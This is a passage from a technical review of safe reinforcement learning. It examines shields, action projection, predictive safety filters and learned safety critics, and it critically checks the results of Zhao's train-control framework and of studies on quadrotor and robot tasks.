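By itself, the automaton detects a violation only when it happens. To prevent violations, the shield also needs an abstraction, a finite model that includes everything the real system could do and may include more. An abstraction of the train could divide speeds into bands 1 km/h wide. Zhao gives the maximum acceleration as 1.2 m/s² and the usual control cycle as 0.2 seconds, so full traction adds at most 0.24 m/s, or 0.86 km/h, per cycle. After one cycle at full traction, a train in the band from 117 to 118 km/h could be in the same band or the next.

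Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. In each turn, the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller loses if the automaton enters its error state. The winning region W contains every state from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.

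To find W, a program starts with all states except the error state. It removes each state in which some choice by the environment leaves the controller without an action that keeps the system in the set. Each removal can make other states losing, so the program repeats the check until it finds no more states to remove. W is the finite counterpart of the largest invariant safe set.

Suppose the speed limit falls from 120 to 80 km/h at a sign. At 1.2 m/s², the train needs

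(33.3² − 22.2²) / (2 × 1.2) ≈ 257 m

to slow down. A train travelling at 120 km/h, 200 m before the sign, obeys the present limit but can no longer obey the next one. The game removes such states from W, provided that the abstraction records the train's position. If the train has just used traction, the coasting rule adds another 6.7 m, the distance covered in one cycle at 120 km/h. Zhao's worked example avoids this problem because its limit is constant.

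Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank as an example. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and take the level past 99. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve can be reopened.

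### Replacing a proposed action

Zhao uses a post-posed shield, which checks each action after the learner proposes it and replaces any action that would lead out of W. At 118.5 km/h, full traction for 0.2 seconds could take the train to 119.4 km/h, which is above the limit, so the shield replaces it, for instance with coasting. Zhao assumes the line has no slope steep enough to accelerate a coasting train. On a steeper descent, coasting could also break the limit, and the coasting rule would forbid braking straight after traction, so the shield would have to block traction earlier.

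A coarse abstraction causes unnecessary interventions. With bands of 1 km/h, the shield treats all speeds between 118 and 119 km/h as the same and blocks full traction for all of them, even though a train at exactly 118 km/h would only have reached 118.9 km/h. Narrower bands reduce these interventions but make the game larger.

The example has three actions, but DDPG and SAC output a number between −1 and 1. In Zhao's simulation, positive values mean traction and negative values mean braking, so only 0 means coasting. An actor with exploration noise will almost never output exactly 0. A designer would therefore have to count a range around 0 as coasting, or the coasting rule would trigger an intervention at nearly every change from traction to braking.

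Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a preemptive shield, which gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. This suits algorithms that select from a finite set of actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such lists to train PPO in small grid worlds. Its shields can also permit a limited risk. In a world with a slippery cliff above lava, the risk threshold, set to 0.01 or 0.001, determined how far the shield kept the agent from the lava. For continuous actions, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests projecting the learner's action onto the nearest safe one.

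### What the proof assumes about the train

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can violate the rule only after doing something that the abstraction excludes. This holds during training and deployment, however the learner works. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some system consistent with the abstraction could then violate the rule whatever the learner did afterwards. The shield is therefore a perfect module for the abstraction, but it may be too cautious or too permissive for the real train.

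The shield is too permissive if its abstraction overstates how strongly the train can brake, as with the vehicle on a wet road. If wet rails limit deceleration to 0.9 m/s², a train that starts braking 257 m before the sign passes it at about 92 km/h.

The shield has to work only in systems that match its abstract model, so its construction counts any departure from that model as a win for the controller. After such a departure, every action leads to a winning state, and the shield no longer blocks any of them. A designer who wants protection to continue after an unexpected observation must add a reset or a separate fallback policy.

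A shield can work even with a simple abstraction of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which chooses from a finite list of actions, to steer a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which walls lay within 60 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, giving it a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so a warning at 60 pixels left enough room to turn away. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. None of their experiments used continuous actions.

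Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* shows one way to reduce this need for systems with a particular linear structure. The method computes a safe set from recorded data, enlarges it during training, and accepts the larger set only if it passes a separate certification step.

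### The train task

Zhao's SSA-DRL framework combines a shield, a search tree, an additional actor and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The state is the train's position, speed and running time. The action sets the percentage of traction or braking power. The simulated train weighs 337.8 tonnes, and its maximum traction force depends on its speed.

The reward is the negative sum of three terms: energy use, with a credit for energy recovered in braking; deviation from the schedule; and a penalty of 10 for abrupt changes in acceleration. None of them penalises speeding, because Zhao relies on the shield to enforce the speed limit. A late train can therefore improve its reward by speeding, unless the shield stops it.

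### The search tree

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one fixed in advance. When the shield rejects an action, Zhao instead looks for the safe action with the highest long-term reward, which a search tree estimates by simulating the next few steps.

1. The shield supplies a list of safe actions.
2. The program simulates one step for each of them and records the reward and the new state.
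3. In each new state, the policy network proposes several actions. The shield checks them, and the program simulates only the safe ones. Each resulting state becomes a branch of the tree.
4. The program repeats step 3 until it reaches the step at which the learner will next update its networks.
5. It deletes all branches that did not reach that step.
6. It works back from the ends of the tree. The value of a state at the end is its simulated reward. The value of any other state is its reward plus 0.9 times the average value of its children.
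7. The train executes the safe action with the highest value.

Suppose the shield allows coasting and light braking. Coasting has an immediate simulated reward of −2, and its two branches have values of −3 and −5, which average −4, so its value is −2 + 0.9 × (−4) = −5.6. Light braking has a lower immediate reward, −3, but both its branches have a value of −2, so its value is −3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −4.8. The train brakes lightly because that value is higher.

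The tree's depth varies because it stops at the next network update, after which the policy might not choose the simulated actions. Zhao updates the networks every five steps, so the tree is at most five steps deep. If the shield rejects an action one step before an update, the tree is only one step deep, and the search ranks the safe actions by immediate reward alone.

With a control cycle of 0.2 seconds, the tree's five steps cover one second, but slowing from 120 to 80 km/h takes more than nine seconds. The tree is too short to prepare for a lower speed limit, so the shield must already account for the limit in W. The tree's values also ignore how close a candidate comes to being unsafe, because the program drops unsafe branches before averaging. A candidate with one good continuation and nine unsafe ones can still get the highest value.

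Zhao presents a proof that the tree's choice is at least as good as the policy network's. It adapts the standard policy improvement argument: if changing one action raises the expected return, the changed policy is at least as good as the original. Zhao admits that the proof is not very rigorous, because the argument needs an unlimited horizon and the tree stops at the next update. Zhao also takes it as obvious that the safe replacement has a higher expected return than the network's own choice. But the reward contains no penalty for speeding, so a rejected action that gets a late train to the station on time can have the higher return. The shield's safety does not depend on this proof, since every action the tree can select is already on the shield's list.

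The convergence claim has a similar weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues show that any algorithm that converges on an ordinary decision process also converges behind a shield, provided the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. Zhao relies on this result, but the search tree simulates the current policy network, so its choice in a given state can change whenever the network is updated. Even without a shield, DDPG and SAC have no convergence guarantee when they use neural networks.

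### The additional actor

A learner that trains behind a shield alone may never learn to stay within the limit, because the shield silently corrects its mistakes. Zhao argues against this because the agent could not stay safe on its own, and because computing replacement actions at many steps could take longer than the control cycle allows.

SSA-DRL therefore trains a second policy network, the additional actor, on the best runs so far. A separate replay buffer stores complete runs ranked by total reward, and a better run replaces the worst one in the buffer. The stored actions are those the train executed after any correction. Training reduces the mean squared error between the additional actor's output and these actions. After training, the additional actor replaces the original one.

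The additional actor learns by imitation, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Suppose the train is at 118.9 km/h, the stored action is to coast, and the additional actor outputs 0.15. The squared error is only 0.0225, but if full traction gives 1.2 m/s², this output adds 0.13 km/h in one cycle, ignoring drag, and takes the train to 119.03 km/h. The additional actor also has little data on states that the best runs never visited. Zhao states that the shield is still needed after training and claims only that it will intervene less.

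### Interventions on Chengdu line 17

The simulations cover 16 routes, made up of eight sections of line 17 in Chengdu, each run in both directions. Zhao trained DDPG and SAC on each route, first with only a shield and then with the full framework. *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version with the same four components, also evaluated on 16 sections.

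Zhao reports no overspeed events on any of the 16 routes with either algorithm. A valid shield should produce this result whatever the actor has learned. The result indicates that the program works as intended in simulation, but it does not test the model the shield relies on, because the experiments used no real train.

The intervention counts are more informative about what the actors learned. The table gives averages per run over all 16 routes, calculated from Zhao's counts for each route.

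| Phase | SAC, shield alone | SAC, full framework | DDPG, shield alone | DDPG, full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 39.2 | 17.7 | 50.7 | 24.2 |
| After training | 40.7 | 0.09 | 60.5 | 9.6 |

When used alone, the shield corrected the trained networks at least as often as it had during training, which supports Zhao's argument that the networks do not learn to avoid the limit. The full framework roughly halved interventions during training. The additional actor doesn't choose actions in that phase, so the search tree probably caused this reduction. After training, interventions fell by more than 99% for SAC and by 84% for DDPG. Zhao did not test the tree and the additional actor separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the later drop.

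The next table gives running times and interventions after training for six of the 16 routes. In the last two columns, the first number is for the shield alone and the second for the full framework.

| Route | Schedule, s | SAC, s | DDPG, s | SAC interventions | DDPG interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, up | 86 | 135.7 | 106.2 | 31.2 / 0.00 | 92.0 / 5.4 |
| Section 2, up | 183 | 215.5 | 228.3 | 65.0 / 0.04 | 58.4 / 8.4 |
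| Section 3, down | 259 | 267.8 | 293.7 | 103.7 / 0.04 | 126.4 / 9.4 |
| Section 6, down | 106 | 110.0 | 109.5 | 30.3 / 0.12 | 18.8 / 18.6 |
| Section 7, down | 138 | 138.8 | 134.5 | 62.7 / 0.28 | 66.0 / 10.2 |
| Section 8, up | 172 | 170.6 | 180.1 | 29.5 / 0.34 | 37.0 / 4.7 |

Some of the percentage reductions that Zhao prints do not match the counts. On section 7 down, DDPG's interventions fell from 66.0 to 10.2, a reduction of 85%, but Zhao prints 54.55%. In DDPG's training on section 1 down, the count fell from 31.9 to 6.6, a reduction of 79%, but Zhao prints 23.31%. These errors understate the benefit, but others overstate it. On section 4 down, for example, DDPG's training count fell by 22%, not the printed 36.01%.

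The additional actor's success varied by algorithm and route. With it, SAC averaged fewer than one shield intervention per run on every route and none on two. DDPG still needed 27.4 per run on section 7 up, and on section 6 down the extra components made almost no difference. Without a shield, the agent would have taken an action that the shield's model classifies as unsafe in each of those cases.

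### Late trains and energy savings

Zhao allows a margin of 30 seconds around the scheduled running time. On section 1 up, SAC took 135.66 seconds on average instead of the scheduled 86, about 50 seconds late. Its running times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 57.9 seconds. Five of the 32 average times fell outside the margin, two with SAC and three with DDPG.

Trains were late on average in 30 of the 32 combinations of route and algorithm. The delays were larger in the up direction. Over its eight sections, they added up to about 178 seconds for SAC and 168 seconds for DDPG, against a total schedule of just under 19 minutes.

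The shield has nothing to correct when a train runs well below the speed limit, so the delays matter when interpreting the intervention counts. SAC needed no interventions on only two routes, section 1 up and section 4 up, where its trains were 50 and 26 seconds late. The additional actor may have learned partly to avoid the limit by driving slowly. Counts for trains that kept to the schedule would be better evidence that the framework teaches safe driving without causing delays. The closest case is section 7 down, where SAC was less than one second late and averaged 0.28 interventions per run.

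Slow running also accounts for some of the energy savings. On section 1 up, SAC used 29.4 kWh, compared with a planned 52 kWh. The simulated figures are net of energy recovered in braking and the planned ones are not, so the comparison would favour the framework even at equal speed. On section 8 up, the only route where SAC was faster than the schedule, it used 75 kWh, compared with a planned 63 kWh. None of the other 31 averages exceeded the plan.

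### Computing time and the length of a step

The tree search has to finish within the control cycle. On a desktop computer, most actions took less than 0.02 seconds to compute, well within the 0.2 seconds that Zhao gives for real trains. These times include steps without an intervention, when the program only runs the network and the shield. A real-time guarantee would have to be based on the longest search time, because the train needs a replacement action whenever a search runs.

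The simulation appears to use a cycle longer than 0.2 seconds. In one test, a train took 120 seconds to cover section 4, for which Zhao lists a maximum of 54 steps, so each step lasted more than two seconds on average. At 1.2 m/s², full traction over such a step adds almost 10 km/h, so a shield has to block full traction when the train is still that far below the speed limit. A shield that checks the train every 0.2 seconds could allow it until the train is within about 1 km/h of the limit. The intervention counts would therefore probably differ on a real controller.

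### Transfer to other sections

Zhao also tested networks trained on section 8 on the other seven sections, using DDPG in the up direction and SAC in the down direction. They were compared with an artificial actor that proposed full traction at every step. This actor can complete a run because the shield slows the train whenever necessary. In the up direction on section 1, the shield intervened 102 times for the artificial actor and 48 times for the transferred DDPG network. The comparison distinguishes networks that can drive from those that reach the station only because the shield corrects them.

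| Section | DDPG, up: schedule / actual, s | DDPG interventions | SAC, down: schedule / actual, s | SAC interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 / 95 | 48 | 92 / 97 | 0 |
| 2 | 183 / 200 | 56 | 204 / 391 | 0 |
| 3 | 276 / 1,147 | 38 | 259 / 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 104 / 120 | 18 | 101 / 139 | 0 |
| 5 | 104 / 125 | 18 | 103 / 134 | 0 |
| 6 | 105 / 123 | 21 | 106 / 117 | 0 |
| 7 | 105 / 151 | 39 | 138 / 293 | 0 |

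On section 3, the DDPG train took 19 minutes for a trip scheduled to take less than five. SAC needed no interventions, but it exceeded the 30-second margin on five of the seven sections and took nearly twice the scheduled time or more on three of those. Zhao counts the transfer as successful on two sections for SAC and on six for DDPG, including section 7, where the train was 46 seconds late. Zhao concedes that the experiment is not rigorous and concludes only that the networks may be transferable.

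### Disturbed actions

A further test added random disturbances to the actions on section 1, with DDPG in the up direction and SAC in the down direction. Each action had a 10% to 50% chance of changing by a random amount, with a maximum of between 0.1 and 0.5. Zhao compared the disturbed runs with the original ones using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two curves have exactly the same shape. The coefficient stayed above 0.985 for the speed profiles and above 0.7 for the actions.

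Zhao concludes that the framework may be robust in some scenarios, but correlation does not measure compliance with a speed limit. If a disturbance raised the speed by 5 km/h throughout the run, the correlation would still be 1, even though a train that should travel at 118 km/h would travel at 123 km/h. The shield can correct a disturbance that changes the action before the check, but if the disturbance acts on the motors afterwards, the abstraction must include its largest possible effect. A disturbance of 0.5 at full traction power can add as much as 0.43 km/h in 0.2 seconds, so a shield that ignored it could approve an action at 118.9 km/h that takes the train over the limit.

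## TD3 with action projection, and how a safety module changes learning

With only a shield, Zhao's train networks were still proposing unsafe actions at the end of training. A safety module changes what a learner can learn, because when the module replaces a proposed action, the consequences are those of the replacement. Markgraf and colleagues studied this effect for projection modules, which execute the safe action closest to the proposed one. They trained TD3 and an on-policy algorithm with these modules in two designs that differ in whether the learner's equations include the module.

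### The module as part of the environment or of the policy

In the environment design, the safety module is part of the system TD3 learns to control, and the TD3 algorithm does not change. Its critic estimates Q(s, a) for proposed actions, and its actor's updates follow the critic's gradient with respect to the action, evaluated at the actor's own proposal. The module affects learning only through the rewards and next states in the data.

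In the policy design, the module is the last layer of the actor. The policy is φ(s, μ(s)), and the critic estimates returns only for executed actions. The actor's gradient then has three factors:

∂μ/∂θ · ∂φ/∂a · ∇Q(s, φ(s, μ(s))).

The middle factor measures how the executed action changes with the proposal. Since φ solves an optimisation problem, computing this factor requires differentiating the solution. The critic's target must also use the executed next action, so each critic update requires solving a projection problem for every transition in the batch.

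Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest achievable expected return is the same in both designs. They assume that every state the system reaches has at least one safe action, and that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so the closest one is unique. They also assume that the reward and next state depend only on the executed action.

The two designs can achieve the same returns. Any actor in the environment design, combined with the module, is a policy in the policy design that executes the same actions. Conversely, any policy that outputs only safe actions can serve as the actor in the environment design, because the module leaves safe actions unchanged.

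The theorem compares two ways of training with the same module. Both may fall short of the best safe policy if the module is too restrictive, though Oh and colleagues rule this out for sufficiently permissive modules. The theorem also does not show that training will find the optimum in either design.

### Action aliasing

Suppose that all actions up to 1 are safe in some state. If the actor proposes 1.5 or 3, the module executes 1 instead, so both proposals lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

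In the environment design, an accurate critic gives every proposal above 1 the same value, so its slope at 3 is zero and the actor gets no signal to lower its proposal. In the policy design, the critic can correctly rate an action of 0.4 higher than an action of 1, but this signal does not reach the actor because the critic's slope is multiplied by the slope of φ(a) = min(a, 1), which is zero for every a above 1.

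With several action components, the gradient disappears only in the directions that the module corrects. If only the first component has a limit of 1, the module turns both (1.5, 0.3) and (3, 0.3) into (1, 0.3), and the actor can still improve the second component. If both components have a limit of 1, the module turns (3, 2) into the corner (1, 1), and the actor gets no gradient for either. The linear safety layer has the same weakness, since moving the proposal further along g does not change the executed action.

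Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a single state of a quadrotor task. They trained a critic on random actions, then updated a proposed action with 50 gradient steps. Without a module, the proposed action reached the best action, which was safe. In the environment design, it settled outside the safe set, and its projection was not the best safe action. In the policy design, it also failed to reach the best action, because it made no progress perpendicular to the boundary.

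Aliasing affects the policy design more consistently, because the projection itself creates the zero slope. In the environment design, the actor follows a learned critic, and a neural network rarely reproduces a flat region exactly. The slope left by this error may by chance lead the actor back towards safe actions, although critic errors make TD3 less reliable elsewhere.

### Penalties on corrections

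In the environment design, a penalty on the correction restores the missing slope:

r′ = r − w‖a − φ(s, a)‖².

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5 and 4 for a proposal of 3. The penalty contributes −2w(a − 1) to the slope, which is −1 at 1.5 and −4 at 3, so the actor lowers its proposal. Safe actions have no immediate penalty, and the critic's estimate of the return can guide the actor further down to 0.4.

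For a deterministic actor, this penalty does not reduce the best achievable return, because an actor that proposes the actions the module would have executed behaves identically and incurs no penalty. A large w can still make learning harder, as with penalties for violations.

A reward penalty does not solve the problem in the policy design, where the zero slope of the projection multiplies whatever the critic has learned. An existing remedy adds w‖a − φ(s, a)‖² directly to the actor's loss. This per-sample loss considers only the present correction. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead, a second network that estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties for a proposed action. Its target is

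y = w‖a − φ(s, a)‖² + γQ_pen(s′, μ(s′)).

The actor then follows two gradients. One raises the estimated return and passes through the projection. The other lowers the estimated penalties and bypasses the projection, so it can still update the actor when the proposed action is 3.

The penalty critic can also distinguish between safe actions. Suppose actions 0.4 and 0.9 are both safe, but only 0.9 leads to a state where the module must intervene. The per-sample loss is zero for both, while the penalty critic predicts a lower penalty for 0.4. In single-state demonstrations, the per-sample loss moved the proposal only to the boundary of the safe set, while the penalty critic moved it inside. For proposals above the boundary at 1, an exact penalty critic would have the same slope as the per-sample loss, because they all lead to the same next state. The learned critic probably moved the proposal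 past the boundary partly because it smooths out the sharp change in slope there.

### Experiments with TD3 and A2C

Markgraf and colleagues used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor at a fixed point, steering a point robot around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They tested both TD3 and advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy. They trained each variant seven times, tested each trained network on ten random seeds, and tried weights w of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

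The table gives TD3's mean returns. For variants with a weight, it shows the best of the four results.

| Task | Environment design | With reward penalty | Policy design | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
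| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy design did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs failed to converge. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task, according to the paper's statistical tests. The comparison favours variants that had four attempts over those that had one, because the best weight was chosen after testing.

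The reward penalty was less reliable than the example with a limit of 1 suggests. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and raised the return. On the pendulum and building tasks, the penalty lowered TD3's mean return at all four weights. On the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

On the obstacle task, a large penalty (w = 2) even increased interventions, from 84 to 97 per episode, and the return fell to −48.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to balancing the task against safety. An obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best path runs close to the unsafe region. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, by contrast, the goal state is at the centre of the safe set, so avoiding corrections also helps with the task.

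A2C should learn identically in both designs. Its critic estimates the value of a state, not of an action. Its actor update makes proposals more likely if they led to better returns than expected, and never differentiates through the projection. The experiments confirmed this prediction for the unmodified designs. Aliasing still hurt A2C on the pendulum, with a return of −177 and 170 interventions per episode. A penalty with w = 0.5 improved the return to −25 and reduced interventions to fewer than one per episode.

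The published results for the building task appear to contain a copying error. The figures for the per-sample loss are identical in every digit for A2C and TD3, so at least one set must be wrong, possibly the one that the −13.6 in the table comes from.

Training TD3 took 3.6 to 12.3 times as long in the policy design as in the environment design. The obstacle task had the smallest increase because its projection only has to find the closest point in a given set of actions. In the other three tasks, the projection must ensure that every state reachable under the allowed disturbances stays inside an invariant safe set. The reward penalty added no measurable time. The extra time is spent in training, since a deployed controller solves one projection per step in either design.

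Markgraf and colleagues leave SAC out of the theory and experiments because its additional terms would require extensive derivations. SAC's actor also follows the critic's slope, so aliasing should affect it too. Its random proposals may reduce the problem, because the critic's slope still reaches the actor at any proposed actions that are safe.

### Proposed and executed actions in the replay buffer

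When a safety module can change the action the agent proposes, a stored transition describes the system alone only if it contains the executed action. If it contains the proposed action instead, it describes the system and the module together.

An on-policy learner such as PPO has to store the action the policy proposed, because its update uses the probability the policy gave that action. Off-policy learners can use either the proposed action or the executed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options for what to store. Suppose the actor proposes 3, the module executes 1, the reward is 5, and the penalty weight is 1.

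| Stored action | Stored transition | What the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | (s, 3, 5, s′) | Proposing 3 has the same value as proposing 1 |
| Proposed, with penalty | (s, 3, 1, s′) | Proposing 3 costs 4 in reward |
| Executed | (s, 1, 5, s′) | The value of 1, but nothing about 3 |
| Both | (s, 3, 1, s′) and (s, 1, 5, s′) | The value of 1, and that proposing 3 is worse by 4 |

Storing only executed actions creates a problem if the rest of TD3 stays the same. The buffer then contains no unsafe actions, but the algorithm still evaluates the critic at the actor's unsafe proposals, both in the target and in the actor update, so the critic has to extrapolate. If it overestimates the value of an unsafe action, the actor moves towards that action, and no later transition corrects the estimate because the module never executes it. Without a module, the system would eventually try the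 action and the critic would learn from the result.

The policy design avoids this gap by projecting the action before each use of the critic. In the environment design, storing the proposed actions keeps the data consistent with what the critic should estimate. Storing both the proposed and the projected action also gives the critic data on unsafe proposals and keeps a record of the actions actually applied to the system.

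### Whose entropy SAC rewards

SAC adds a further choice, which is whether the entropy in its objective should be that of the proposed or the executed action. The algorithm normally computes entropy from the probability density of the proposed action, but projection changes the distribution. All proposals above 1 become exactly 1, so that single point has positive probability. The density there is infinite, so the term −α log π in SAC's target would not be finite either. Markgraf and colleagues also note that the density of projected actions generally has no closed formula.

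In the environment design, SAC can keep using the entropy of the proposals, but it then rewards randomness even when the module removes it. Suppose, ignoring action bounds, that the proposals have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Doubling the standard deviation raises the objective by 0.69α, but the module replaces all but about three in ten million proposals with 1, so the executed actions vary almost no more than before.

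This can also distort the automatic tuning of α, because the spread of unsafe proposals counts towards the average entropy. SAC may then lower α and explore less in states where the module doesn't intervene. A penalty on corrections counteracts the effect, because a wider spread makes large corrections more common. In the example, doubling the standard deviation adds about 0.12w to the average penalty.

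### Replacement, projection and masking

A module can also avoid aliasing by choosing the executed action differently. Krasowski and colleagues classified 47 earlier works by how they choose this action, then tested projection against two alternatives, replacement and masking.

Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and executes a safe action instead, either drawn at random from the safe set or chosen by a fallback policy. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. For a finite list of actions, masking works like the preemptive shield. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole action range to fit the safe range. If the actuator accepts values from −4 to 4 and only −1 to 1 is safe, masking divides every proposal by four, so 1.5 becomes 0.375 and 3 becomes 0.75.

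Under masking, different proposals therefore remain different, and the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. SAC's entropy also stays well defined. In this example, the executed action's entropy is lower than the proposal's by ln 4 (about 1.39). However, this version of masking requires a safe range with the same centre as the full range. For the vehicle 10.5 m from the wall, only braking at about 2.5 m/s² or more is safe. If its full range is −5 to 5 m/s², the safe range would have to be centred on 0, which is itself unsafe.

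Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They used five learners: TD3, SAC, a deep Q-network, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They trained each learner ten times per setting. All three methods used the same invariant safe set, computed in advance for bounded disturbances. The protected learners had no safety violations, while the unprotected learners still had violations after converging.

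On the quadrotor, with proposed actions stored and no penalty, random replacement had the highest average reward over the five learners and needed fewer interventions than projection. A likely reason is that it makes unsafe proposals less attractive. Suppose the safe range is −1 to 1 and an executed action a earns −(a − 0.9)². Projection turns a proposal of 3 into 1, which earns −0.01, almost the maximum of 0, so the learner loses almost nothing by relying on the module. A random safe action earns −1.14 on average, so the critic assigns 3 a low value.

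Adding a penalty gave the best reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and even beat the average of the unprotected learners. Krasowski and colleagues also found that combining a fallback action with a penalty was simple to implement and among the best-performing methods. Storing the executed action, alone or with the proposed action, improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

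We can't tell from these averages what TD3 or SAC should store, because two of the five learners are versions of PPO, for which storing executed actions clearly worsened training, and a third chooses from a finite list of actions. The intervention rate for masking also can't be compared with the others. Masking rescales every action, so Krasowski and colleagues measured the average size of the safe action set instead of counting corrected steps.

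### PPO with a predictive safety filter

Computing a large invariant safe set in advance is often the hardest part of building a safety module. A predictive safety filter replaces much of that work with planning at every step. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested such a filter with PPO on a small quadrotor in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024).

At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of H actions a₀, a₁, …, whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal:

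minimise ‖a₀ − a_proposed‖² subject to

- every predicted state and action stays within its limits,
- the last predicted state lies in a terminal set, a small invariant safe set with a known controller.

The system executes only a₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. The rest of the old plan remains available as a fallback that leads to the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. To allow for model error, the plan must satisfy the limits for every state that a bounded error could produce.

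For the vehicle approaching the wall, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stopped before the wall. Full braking from 10 m/s takes 2 seconds, so a filter with a 3-second planning horizon can find a safe plan from that speed. With a 1-second horizon, it can't approve any state with a speed above 5 m/s, because the vehicle couldn't stop within the horizon. A shorter horizon therefore makes the filter more restrictive, while a longer one increases the computation at every step.

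Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to PPO's training. They filtered every action, subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of the filter's correction, and started episodes only in states where the filter could find a plan. The simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure eight that ran slightly outside its permitted region, so following the path exactly was unsafe. The maximum return was 250. They trained each version five times and tested all of them with the filter on from 100 starting states.

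| Training | Test return | Training steps with violations | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 200.2 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The largest benefit was fewer violations during training. The return was only 2% higher than with the best violation penalty, and the standard deviations were about 14. Training with the filter also reduced chattering at the limits. The rate of change of the motor commands fell from 16.4 with plain PPO to 7.5 with a correction weight of 1, and to 3.0 with a weight of 100.

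In a comparison of the individual changes, plain PPO needed 2.5 times as many steps to exceed a return of 200 as versions with filtered actions and safe starts. With all three changes, each step took about five times as long, so the reduction in steps did not save computing time. The reduction would matter more on a physical system, where each step takes time and causes wear.

The remaining 0.22% is about one violation every two 250-step episodes. These violations occurred because the researchers softened the state limits so that the filter could always return an action. In tests after training, the filter prevented all violations.

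The researchers also trained controllers in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real quadrotor. The task was again a figure eight, with a maximum return of 375. With the filter active in flight, plain PPO scored 263.5, PPO with a violation penalty scored 311.7, and the version with all three changes scored 316.1. That last version violated limits in 6.3% of its training steps in the simulator, where noise was added.

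For these experiments, the researchers set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the mean measured error plus three standard deviations. They didn't use the largest measured error, 0.127, because of outliers. The filter's proof requires every error to stay within the bound, so it doesn't apply to flights with errors above 0.052, which the researchers had already measured.

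## SAC with learned safety critics and reachability filters

The predictive filter requires a model of the system and a terminal set, and a control barrier function requires a designer who can construct one. A robot that sees only through a camera usually has neither available. A program can instead use the same kind of critic that SAC uses for rewards to learn from data which actions lead to failure. A learned module requires less prior knowledge, but it makes errors like any other trained network.

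### A critic that predicts failure

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine two policies. SAC trains a task policy for reward alone, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of a proposed action is too high. A safety critic supplies this estimate. Let c be 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Since every episode ends at its first violation, the critic's equation is

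Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the next action that the two policies together would execute. With γ_risk = 1, Q_risk would be the probability of ever violating the constraint. With a smaller γ_risk, later violations count less. The module executes the proposed action if its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε_risk. Otherwise it executes an action from the recovery policy, which training adjusts to minimise Q_risk.

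The critic needs examples of failure before the task policy starts to act. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them with simple controllers that, for instance, steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper lifts a block, 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions contained violations. The critic and the recovery policy train on these data first and keep learning during task training. Results were much worse without this pretraining, but 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance on the block task.

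The task policy's replay buffer contains the proposed actions, while the buffer for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed ones. A task policy trained on executed actions rarely completed the task, because it never learned what its own proposed actions led to.

The recovery policy has two versions. One is a network trained with the critic's gradient, as in DDPG. The other learns a model of the system and uses it to plan a short sequence of actions with a low total Q_risk.

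### Tests of Recovery RL

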